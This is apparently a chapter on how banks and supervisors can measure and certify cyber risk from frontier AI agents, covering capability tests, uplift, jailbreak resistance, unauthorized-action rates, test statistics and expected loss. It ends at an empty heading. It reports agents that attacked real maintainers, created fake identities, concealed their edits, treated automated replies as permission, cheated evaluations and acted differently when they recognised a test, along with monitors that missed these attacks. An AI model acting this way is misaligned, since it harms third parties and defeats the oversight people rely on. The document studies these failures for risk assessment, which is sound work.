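Most published evidence on cyber-capable models consists of capability scores, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has produced much of it. One of its tests, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The model has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

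A later version of Mythos Preview completed the first simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a second one that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. Anthropic had not released a new model in between, so a bank relying on the April score would have been using an outdated result for a model with the same name.

The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the model. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. A bank with a security team on duty all night can't treat "6 in 10" as its own chance of a break-in.

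AISI also tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, defined as the time a human expert would need. It measured this time for over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold in a year. Its February 2026 estimate was a doubling every 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, though it was unclear whether this was the start of a faster trend.

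By then the test was nearly too easy for the strongest models. It had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest took 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limited how much text the models could process. Without that limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a task length. The figures for the strongest models therefore depend heavily on an artificial limit and on six tasks. They are still good evidence that capability is growing quickly, since AISI's pre-Mythos estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model it leaves out.

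### A harder network, solved in every completed run

AISI then spent five months building a harder test, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The test simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research, with encrypted or signed internal traffic, security software on its machines and separate domains for office work, administration and research. AISI did not plant an attack route. The models had network access but no passwords and had to recover an encoded form of the research domain's administrator password.

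On 1 December, AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, even though it had earlier achieved the best result on The Last Ones, The Decoder reports. A supervisor who had set a limit of 50 percent on Zero Energy would have seen OpenAI's models go from 0 to 100 percent between one generation and the next, with no earlier score approaching the limit.

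Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists most of the result's many caveats. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and some Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, and nobody was watching the network. A mistake in the network's router let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organization. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

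Cost can still distinguish between models that succeed 100 percent of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Cost is also closer to what a bank cares about, because it affects how many criminals can afford to try. At $168 per run, $10,000 would pay for about 60 runs. But these figures are for attacking an unmonitored network, and an attacker would also have to get past the model's safeguards.

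Capability scores can be gamed, including by the model being tested. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Models searched the internet for solutions, for example, and one ran code on an outside service to get into AISI's own testing system, according to The Decoder. The model did this during a task that was impossible to solve because AISI had misconfigured it. A score that counts solved tasks without checking how the model solved them could therefore be too high.

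Some tests come closer to real conditions. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes one that asks the model to achieve a goal by attacking current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaw. A bank runs much of the same software, so a model's success on this test should concern the bank more than success on a puzzle. The test still measures only what an attacker could achieve with the model, not how many attackers will try or how the bank will respond.

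### Why a high score can argue for release and against it

Attackers and defenders do nearly the same work to find a way into a bank's network. A model with a higher capability score is therefore more dangerous to release to attackers, but defenders also lose more if it is withheld from them.

AISI has seen the second effect on its own systems. Its staff spent two weeks using frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in a test copy of its research platform. AISI reports that they found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Britain's Government Cyber Coordination Centre has also tested frontier models for defending public services, in a trial it describes in *When AI Leaves the Lab*.

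The argument for giving defenders early access depends on how long they have before attackers catch up. In 2026, AISI found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tests, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. If a bank repairs 25 serious flaws a week, it can repair about 430 to 760 in that time. A bank that gets the model only when criminals have an equivalent one will still have all of those flaws open.

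However, each additional user is another chance for someone to steal or misuse access, and early access helps only defenders who can make repairs. A bank that already has more findings than it can handle may gain little from a model that finds more. The gap may also be different for Astra, which came out after AISI made its measurements. Deciding on early access would require estimates of how fast defenders repair flaws, how soon attackers will catch up and how likely access is to leak, none of which the capability score measures.

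### Uplift

Uplift measures how much the model adds to what people can already do. In a simple experiment, one group tries to break into a practice network with ordinary tools, and a similar group tries with the same tools plus the model. If 10 percent of the first group succeed and 30 percent of the second, the uplift is 20 percentage points. Because the comparison includes existing tools, uplift fits a limit on marginal risk much better than a capability score does. If the participants use the model with its public filters on, the result also reflects how well the filters work.

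*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes such an experiment, which Meta ran in 2024. Sixty-two employees, half of them experts in breaking into systems, attempted one hacking challenge with only the internet and a second of similar difficulty with both the internet and the largest Llama 3 model. Neither experts nor novices did significantly better with the model. That was useful evidence about Llama 3, but it can't reassure a bank in late 2026, when models complete whole attacks by themselves.

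AISI's Zero Energy report does not fill this gap, because AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker. The result does allow a rough estimate for novices. With the safeguards off, someone who would never have broken into that network alone could have handed the job to the model and succeeded in every run that finished. The uplift for that person would be close to the model's success rate. The model might raise experts' success rate much less but still save them a lot of time, so an experiment should record both success and time.

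Uplift has practical drawbacks as a basis for certification. Professional criminals don't volunteer for experiments, and the employees or students who take their place may use the model less skillfully or persistently. Recruiting people and running the experiment can take months, by which time the developer may have replaced the model. Small effects that matter are also hard to detect. The regulator in the earlier example allowed the success rate of attempted bank thefts to rise by 0.2 percentage points. If 1 percent of attempts succeeded without the model, a study would need tens of thousands of participants to detect that increase reliably.

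### How hard the safeguards are to defeat

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters to catch what gets through. A jailbreak is a way of wording or arranging requests that gets around these protections, and a universal jailbreak works on many different requests. The time experts need to find a universal jailbreak is a measure of how strong the safeguards are.

AISI's testers needed minutes to get past the protections of one generation of models and several hours for the next, roughly a 40-fold improvement, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government release from December 2025. The testers still got past the protections of every system they examined, and the level of protection varied between companies.

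This metric responds to safeguards by definition, which is an advantage over a capability score. A supervisor could require that a team of experts fail to find a universal jailbreak in 200 hours. But later attackers may need much less effort than the first. Once someone shares a working jailbreak, other people can copy it in minutes. Attackers can also automate the search. In February 2026, AISI announced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so a pass mark in hours of human work may correspond to far fewer hours of an attacker's time.

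Developers can improve the result by fixing the bypasses that testers have already found. OpenAI says it checked that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks from earlier testing and then attacked the model with its latest automated tools. Repeating old attacks catches protections that an update has broken, but new attacks provide better evidence of how well the model would resist a criminal with a new idea.

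For a bank, the strength of a developer's safeguards matters mainly for the risk that outsiders will misuse the model. Even for that risk, it tells the bank only about that developer's model, and criminals who can't get past the filters may turn to an open-weight model that is a few months behind.

### How often the agent leaves its scope

The unauthorized action rate is the most relevant measurement for the bank's own agent. In September 2026, AISI published rates for three OpenAI models in a simulated security test. It looked for supply chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install. The instructions did not authorize such attacks, but GPT-6 Astra completed one in 29.2 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra created fake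 identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra occasionally completed an attack. AISI had switched off the filters that OpenAI designed to block this behavior, so the figures apply to the model without its usual protection. Signs that the test was a simulation may also have changed Astra's behavior.

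OpenAI's tests ranked the two newer models in the opposite order, and OpenAI describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope. The table combines AISI's result with OpenAI's, as reported in Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: completed an unauthorized supply chain attack | 29.2% of runs | 6.3% of runs |
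| OpenAI: serious misbehavior flags in a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks | 34 | 73 |

These results can all be true because a model's rate of unauthorized actions varies with the setting. AISI used information from earlier incidents to provoke a particular kind of attack. OpenAI's large simulation used the company's internal coding tasks, and Astra was flagged about once in 1,600. Astra had fewer flags overall than Sol in that simulation, but it searched for passwords and other credentials more often. A bank whose agent has no web access should not expect either 29.2 percent or one in 1,600. It has to measure the rate for its own approved configuration, and might use AISI's method of building tests around known incidents.

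The rate also depends on what counts as unauthorized. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment. It sometimes treated that as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. In a separate AISI test, agents had live internet access so that they could download tools. According to AISI, they acted against real people and organizations without permission in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and an OpenAI model took the other two. OpenAI pointed out that the instructions named the networks to attack and several systems that were off limits. AISI meant the agents to attack only the simulated networks, but an agent with internet access can reach many systems that the instructions don't mention.

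A bank can avoid much of this ambiguity. If its agent may write to only 20 named machines, the bank can count every attempt to write to any other machine, without judging the agent's intent. It should count blocked and successful attempts separately. A better network barrier will reduce the successes but may not reduce the attempts, which matter if the barrier fails.

The bank also has to fix the mix of tasks before testing, because the violation rate depends on it. If the agent leaves its scope 10 times in 1,000 difficult runs, the rate is 1 percent. Adding 9,000 easy runs with no violations lowers the rate to 0.1 percent, although the agent is still as dangerous on the difficult tasks. The rate also counts a harmless connection attempt and a deleted payment database as one violation each, unless the bank sorts violations by severity.

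A score of zero is hard to interpret because GPT-5.5 may have completed no supply chain attacks either because it followed its instructions or because it was not capable of finishing one. AISI's method is also best at finding repeats of known failures. The institute called detecting new kinds of failure "an urgent and open technical question".

### Expected loss per year

Expected loss is the yearly total of each possible loss multiplied by its likelihood. It is the only one of the five metrics in the bank's own terms. The estimate should fall if the bank takes away the agent's password for a live system, and a board can compare it with a limit in dollars. The metric also can't saturate, because a more capable model changes the estimate.

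Nobody can observe expected loss directly. The analyst has to calculate it from the unauthorized action rate, the number of runs, the chance that other safeguards fail and the cost of an outage. Some of those inputs will be guesses, and someone who wants approval can make each guess slightly optimistic. A capability score is less relevant to the bank but much easier for a second tester to check.

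Expected loss is an average, so it can also obscure the risk of a very large loss. A 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing $1 billion has the same expected loss as a certain loss of $1 million a year, but the first might close a small bank while the second is a routine expense. A board that uses expected loss therefore needs a separate limit on the probability of a very large loss.

### The thresholds that developers use

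OpenAI's main metric is capability. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High cyber level if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

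On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It later concluded that Astra had. OpenAI's evidence included an attack in which the model escaped a web browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. The model had also combined flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. A few such demonstrations can show that a dangerous ability exists, which is all a capability threshold requires, but they don't give a bank a rate to compare with its limit. To apply the threshold, people also still have to judge what counts as "hardened" and how many systems are "many".

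The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in February 2026 centers on published risk reports and safety roadmaps. It dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. A bank reading one of these reports would mostly be judging an argument, so it would still have to decide for itself what counts as safe enough.

xAI has published definite numbers. Its risk management framework requires that a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, meaning requests for dangerous help, and give dishonest answers less than half the time on one benchmark of honesty. A model can clearly fail these criteria, which is a real merit. But an attacker can ask more than once. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 20 chance of working, 20 attempts would succeed at least once about 64 percent of the time. The honesty limit is also very lenient for a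 bank, which could hardly use an agent that misreported its work in 40 percent of cases.

Stelling and colleagues compared the 2025 frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from older high-risk industries. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent (Cohere) to 34 percent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, so developers could make up much of their shortfall without new science. Most developers scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. The scores involve judgment, and some developers have since rewritten their frameworks.

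The review also describes a way to combine metrics, in which a developer pairs a threshold for an indicator of risk with a required level of protection. For a bank, the threshold might be that a model can solve Zero Energy. The required protection might be that, in tests with the bank's own tools, the agent never gets past the network barrier and tries to leave its scope in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs. Someone would then have to show why that level of protection keeps the bank's risk within its limit once a model reaches the threshold. If nobody can, the review's standard is to pause until better controls exist.

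## Testing: how many runs are enough, and do the results carry over

Suppose a bank requires that its flaw-finding agent try to leave its scope in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs. The agent completes 300 test runs without trying once. That is too few runs to show that it meets the requirement, because an agent that tried once in every 200 runs on average would still have a 22 percent chance of completing 300 clean ones. The bank can use statistics to calculate how many runs it needs. It is harder to know whether the agent will behave in ordinary work as it did in the tests, and AISI and Anthropic both had unpleasant surprises about this in 2026.

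### What a clean record rules out

Let p be the chance that the agent leaves its scope on any one run. If the runs are independent, the chance that n of them in a row are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is very close to e^(−np). To get a 95 percent upper limit, a tester looks for the failure rate at which a clean record would be only 5 percent likely:

e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = ln 20 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n

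Any higher failure rate would make a clean record even less likely, so the tester rules those rates out. In the table below, each run takes four hours, the limit in the bank's approved configuration, and the bank runs 100 copies of the agent at once.

| Clean testing | 95% upper limit on failure rate | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 300 runs | 1 in 100 runs | 12 hours |
| 3,000 runs | 1 in 1,000 runs | 5 days |
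| 300,000 runs | 1 in 100,000 runs | 500 days |
| 3 billion hours | 1 in a billion hours | About 3,400 years |

A bank can easily carry out the 3,000 runs its requirement calls for. The 300,000 runs would take longer than most frontier models stay current, unless the bank paid for many more copies of the model. The last row is aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure.

The board's limit on the chance of stopping payments is 1 in 100,000 a year. If the agent runs 1,000 times a year, that is 1 in 100 million per run, and the bank would need 300 million clean runs to show that the agent meets it. Testing the agent alone will not show this, so most of the safety has to come from the barriers around the agent.

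The formula is also easy to misuse. A bank has to choose the number of runs in advance and accept the result. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, a series of 3,000 runs will still show no failures about 5 percent of the time, so a bank that runs ten series and reports only the best one has a 40 percent chance of showing its supervisor a series with no failures. A single failure in 3,000 runs raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1 in 630. If the bank then rewrites the agent's instructions to prevent that failure, it has a new configuration and must start counting again.

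### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

Two papers from 1993 made this problem well known among engineers of critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered several ways to avoid the enormous amount of testing and found that none worked. One was to have separate teams write two versions of a program, in the hope that both would rarely fail at once. But calculating how rarely depends on the versions failing independently, and nobody can confirm that at such low failure rates without waiting for joint failures, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

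Littlewood and Strigini showed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that if an engineer starts with no knowledge of a program's failure rate and then sees it run for some period without failing, the program has only about an even chance of getting through another period of the same length. They concluded that nobody had a way to validate extremely high reliability in complex software, even by combining tests with other kinds of evidence.

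Kalra and Paddock applied the same arithmetic to automated vehicles in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Driving in the United States led to about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that automated cars did no worse, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by that rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. Waymo had reported nearly that many miles by September 2026, but the calculation would apply only if there had been no deaths and the driving software had stayed the same throughout.

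### What earlier evidence can add

Testers rarely start out knowing nothing, and Bayesian methods let them combine test results with a prior, which is how confident they were before the tests. The usual objection is that a tester can get almost any answer by choosing a convenient prior. Littlewood, Strigini and their collaborators later developed conservative Bayesian methods, in which the tester commits to only one or two modest beliefs and assumes the worst about everything else.

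Suppose the bank's engineers are 80 percent confident, from the agent's design and its past use, that it leaves its scope at most once in 100,000 runs. They have no further opinion. The most pessimistic assumption that fits this belief is an 80 percent chance that the rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 and a 20 percent chance that it is just above the bank's limit of 1 in 1,000. After n clean runs, the odds that the agent meets the limit are

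(0.8 / 0.2) × e^(n × (0.001 − 0.00001))

For 95 percent confidence, the odds must reach 19 to 1, which takes about 1,600 runs instead of 3,000. Engineers who were only 50 percent confident beforehand would still need almost 3,000. If they were already 95 percent confident, they would need no tests, but their conclusion would then be based entirely on their prior belief.

Earlier evidence can therefore halve the testing needed in this example. It helps much less with extreme targets. With a similar prior, aviation would still need about 1.6 billion clean hours instead of three billion.

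For a frontier model, the belief often comes from the record of earlier models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses experience with the company's previous models as one argument that severe, hidden misbehavior is unlikely in its current ones. AISI relied on a looser version of this reasoning when it let AI agents use the live internet during cyber tests. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier generations of models and did not reconsider quickly enough as the models became more capable.

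### AISI's July 2026 test

The 3/n bound holds only if the runs are independent, the test resembles the agent's real work, the tester notices every failure, and the agent behaves the same way whether or not it recognizes that it is being tested. In AISI's July test, agents acted against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs, and that test is a useful check on all four conditions.

AISI was comparing an existing simulated network with a new one. Agents built on seven models had to find a protected piece of data. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers leaving a test machine. They found that an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a public open-source project unrelated to the test. AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, but the unauthorized activity had begun on 25 July.

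According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent had researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Safe, as They See It* that an outside developer ran the code in an isolated environment and warned the maintainers, who rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases human vigilance had only narrowly prevented it.

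None of the agents broke out of the test environment, since AISI had deliberately left internet access open. The agents had no instructions for or against deceiving anyone. AISI wrote that it was not clear that models trained to behave well needed to be told not to deceive.

The number of runs per model is small. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35. The other five models took none in 44 runs between them, an average of about nine each. Nine runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 28 percent, so one of those models could have been as prone to this behavior as Mythos 5 without the test revealing it.

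### Runs that influence each other, and failures nobody sees

Even the 21 percent may not be a reliable failure rate, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used this material, so one failure may have made the next more likely.

More often, runs aren't independent because they repeat the same tasks. A bank might write 30 test tasks and run each one 100 times. If the agent nearly always does the same thing on a given task, the bank has learned how it behaves in only 30 situations, and the upper limit on its failure rate across all situations is closer to 1 in 10 than to 1 in 1,000. New tasks add much more information than repeats, but writing them takes staff time.

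A clean record also means only that nobody noticed a failure. If the bank's monitoring catches a random half of all failures, the upper limit doubles to 6/n. Real monitoring can do worse because it may miss a particular kind of failure every time. AISI caught the July attack through general security monitoring because it had no system for monitoring the test in real time. Anthropic tried its monitors on the record of a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The monitors that read the model's reasoning would have missed the attack, because the reasoning led them to classify the targets as simulated. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught such behavior. The bank can avoid being misled by a model's explanations by counting attempted network connections.

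### Tests that leave out the dangerous situation

The test set may be missing the tasks that cause trouble in practice. In some of the July runs, AISI had misconfigured the instructions, which led the agent to wrongly conclude that the task had no permitted solution. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models toward breaking rules, although some agents also broke them when they had everything they needed.

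Anthropic's testing had a similar gap. In September, after studying several incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cyber tests, it wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Anthropic had never tested its models on an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its scope. It has since added such tests and expects that other gaps remain.

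A bank's agent will sometimes get an impossible task too, for example when a test machine crashes or someone forgets to grant access to a file. The bank can look up how often this happens to its human testers and include at least that share of broken tasks in its tests. It should also report the results for those tasks separately.

Some failures take longer to appear than a test lasts. Before Anthropic gave Mythos Preview wider internal use as an agent, it put the model through a new 24-hour review. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviors emerged only afterward, in monitored internal use. In the incidents Anthropic studied in September, each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. The bank's four-hour limit on each run helps because it makes full-length test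 runs practical.

### Drawing out everything the model can do

Some tests are meant to show that a model is unable to do something, such as break through the bank's network barrier. The same bound applies, with each successful break-in counted as a failure. After 3,000 unsuccessful attempts, the bank can claim that the model succeeds in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts of that kind. But a tester with better tools, more time or clearer instructions might quickly get the same model through the barrier.

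AISI switches off developers' filters and has allowed internet access to find out the most a model can do, since a determined attacker will eventually find that out too. Those settings differ greatly from normal use, so the bank needs two sets of runs. In the first, testers try as hard as they can to get the agent through the barriers. The second measures how often the agent takes unauthorized actions in the approved configuration.

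A model might also deliberately perform below its ability, which would make the first set of runs look better than it should. Anthropic's August report lists the possibility that hidden capabilities are stronger than the company believes as a limitation of its analysis.

### When the model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it, which may change its behavior. Test results may therefore be accurate without showing how the model behaves in use, just as a speed camera accurately records a driver who slows down near it but doesn't show how fast the driver goes on other roads.

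Anthropic looks for this awareness in both a model's internal activity and what it writes. A judge then scores each test transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or higher means the awareness appears to have influenced a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored that high. For three earlier models, the figures were 36 percent (Opus 5.5), 35 percent (Mythos 5.1) and 32 percent (Opus 5).

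These figures don't show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. cheema criticizes Anthropic's published account of Mythos 5.2 for giving almost no estimate of the effect's direction or size. The figures may also understate how common the awareness was, which Anthropic's August report lists as another limitation.

A bank can still estimate how much test recognition weakens its results. Suppose its agent recognizes 43 percent of the tests and always behaves well in those. Then only 1,710 of 3,000 clean runs are evidence of how it behaves at other times, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 570, which would be tolerable. But if the agent recognizes every test that tempts it to act outside its scope, the clean runs are almost no evidence of what it would do when faced with a real temptation.

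A model that knows it is being tested can also behave worse than it would in real work, because an attack on a simulated target harms nobody. This becomes dangerous if the model mistakes a real system for a simulated one. In July, Anthropic reported that its models had attacked real organizations, apparently because they believed the targets were part of an exercise. In September, it withdrew that explanation because it had trusted too much in what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Mythos 5 had dismissed considerable evidence that the internet was real. In follow-up questioning, it was also more willing to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the answer. This is direct evidence, though from only one model, that being watched can change what a model writes.

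### The October replays

On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation of the July attack on the open-source project. Both concerned alignment, which AISI (2026) describes as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it is given. Both teams re-created the situation as it stood shortly before the attack and let models continue from there.

The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that AISI researchers gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it carry on or asked whether the attack would do harm. They repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the attack rate did not fall. Every time Mythos 5 misjudged the situation, it mistook a real target for a simulated one.

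In AISI's technical paper, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) add that the model frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it stated that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

In Anthropic's comparison of several of its models, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of replays from one point in the record, against 0 to 13 percent for three other models under similar conditions (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). Brinsa identifies the three as newer Anthropic models.

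Such a large difference is unlikely to be chance, but it has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic doubts that awareness of being tested accounts for it, which would leave better training as the likely cause. AISI considers it unclear whether the newer models behave better or have become better at spotting a test, because in its own tests they mention being evaluated far more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) also describes this disagreement and notes that both organizations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested.

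Which explanation is correct could matter a great deal to a bank. A newer model might begin the attack in 10 percent of replays. If it recognizes the test in 80 percent of replays and never attacks in those, it attacks in half of the rest. But the same 10 percent could also come from a model that is much safer than Mythos 5 and behaves the same whether or not it is being tested.

The replays also start from a history in which an agent has already come close to attacking, so they don't measure the chance of an attack over a whole run. Mythos 5 went ahead in 83 percent of these replays but took unsanctioned actions in only 21 percent of the original runs. A newer model might rarely reach that point, or it might misbehave in a different way that the replay does not include. In Anthropic's September simulation of the software-repository incident, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 took a severely harmful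 action about 30 percent of the time, and Mythos 5 about 80 percent. Both experiments support the claim that Mythos 5 was unusually reckless, but they don't establish a single failure rate for its successors.

On present evidence, a certifier should side with AISI, because the applicant has to show that the agent is safe, and an unexplained improvement does not show this. Anthropic's reading may well be right. Researchers could test it by varying how much a situation looks like a test, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the newer models' attack rate changes.

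Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behavior in a simulation as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. This is clearly the right rule for a bank, because an agent that misbehaves when it thinks it is in a simulation could do the same in the live payment system if it mistook that system for a practice copy.

### Two attempts at better tests

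On 13 November 2026, Anthropic published a paper on gaps in current safety tests. It distinguishes observational tests, which record how a model behaves, from causal tests, which check whether a particular change made the behavior different. This applies to the October dispute because comparing Mythos 5 with newer models is observational, so it cannot separate the effect of better training from that of models getting better at recognizing tests.

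According to Business Standard, the paper mainly criticizes tests that use a single prompt and count refusals. A model may refuse a harmful request at first, then comply after several harmless-looking follow-up questions. Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user and adapt to the answers, and failing the tested model if it responds inappropriately at any point in the conversation. A tester who checks only first answers, even thousands of them, learns little about the twentieth answer in a conversation. A bank's agent has few conversations, but it may read hundreds of files in one run, and an attacker could spread a misleading instruction over several of them.

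The paper also criticizes AI judges, the models that developers use to grade large numbers of test results. These judges can overlook harmful content, prefer longer answers or favor models from their own developer. In a separate benchmark that Anthropic introduced in August, a model judging proposals for AI safety research agreed with experienced researchers only 60 percent of the time. This suggests that a certifier should have people check a sample of the judge's grades and include its error rate in the uncertainty of the result. The 60 percent figure can't be used to estimate that error rate, because judging proposals is harder than spotting a forbidden action.

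The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American agency for measurement standards, is drafting a more general framework for the testing, evaluation, verification and validation of AI systems. In engineering, verification usually means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it does what its users need. An agent that never leaves its scope could pass verification and still fail validation by missing most of the flaws. Agreed methods would let a supervisor compare test results from two banks. NIST took comments on its 2026 draft until 6 October (Watson, 2026, *AI Is Becoming a Bank Risk-Control Problem, Not Just a Tech Experiment*). It is also developing guidance on AI risk for critical infrastructure.

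### Testing where the agent works

A bank with a flaw-finding agent has one advantage over AISI and Anthropic, which are trying to predict how a model will behave in many settings that differ from the test. The bank's agent works in only one isolated environment, so the bank can test it on the same machines, with the same instructions and the same kinds of files, that it uses in its daily work. If the agent behaves well only because the setting resembles a test, its real work will resemble a test too.

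This makes 3,000 clean runs much stronger evidence for the bank's agent than for a general-purpose assistant, but only while the agent stays isolated. If someone accidentally leaves a live password in a source file, the agent may treat this real opportunity as part of an exercise, as Mythos 5 did with its targets. The bank should therefore put realistic passwords in some of its test files, connected only to an alarm, and count how often the agent tries to use one.

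## Estimating the loss, worked for a bank's flaw-finding agent

Clean test runs give an upper bound on how often a bank's agent tries to leave its scope. To compare that bound with the board's limit, someone still has to estimate how often an attempt would get past the bank's safeguards and how much it would then cost. A quantitative risk model makes these estimates with explicit numbers, but such models are still unusual in this field. According to *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026), researchers and companies mostly estimate the likelihood of a cyber loss qualitatively.

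### From attack steps to dollars

An analyst picks a scenario, such as criminals locking a company's files and demanding a ransom, and breaks it into steps that must all succeed. The analyst then gives each step a probability, assuming the earlier ones succeeded. As in a reactor's event tree, multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that one attempt succeeds. Multiplying that chance by the number of attempts a year and the loss from each success gives an expected yearly loss.

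To find out what AI adds, the analyst does the sum twice and subtracts. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives a formula for each type of attack:

Added harm = (N₁ × P₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that one succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. The subscript 1 marks the values with AI, and 0 marks those without it. Suppose criminals make 200 attempts a year, 2 percent succeed and each success costs $5 million, for a total loss of $20 million a year. If AI raises the attempts to 300 and the success rate to 3 percent, the total is $45 million, so AI adds $25 million. The total more than doubles even though the number of attempts and the success rate each rise by half.

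Errors multiply in the same way. Suppose a model has four inputs and the analyst knows each only to within a factor of 3 either way. If the errors are independent, the result is uncertain by a factor of about 9 either way, so the top of the range is 81 times the bottom. Analysts usually calculate this with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a value for each input from its range, multiplies the values together, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows the uncertainty.

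### Nine attack scenarios

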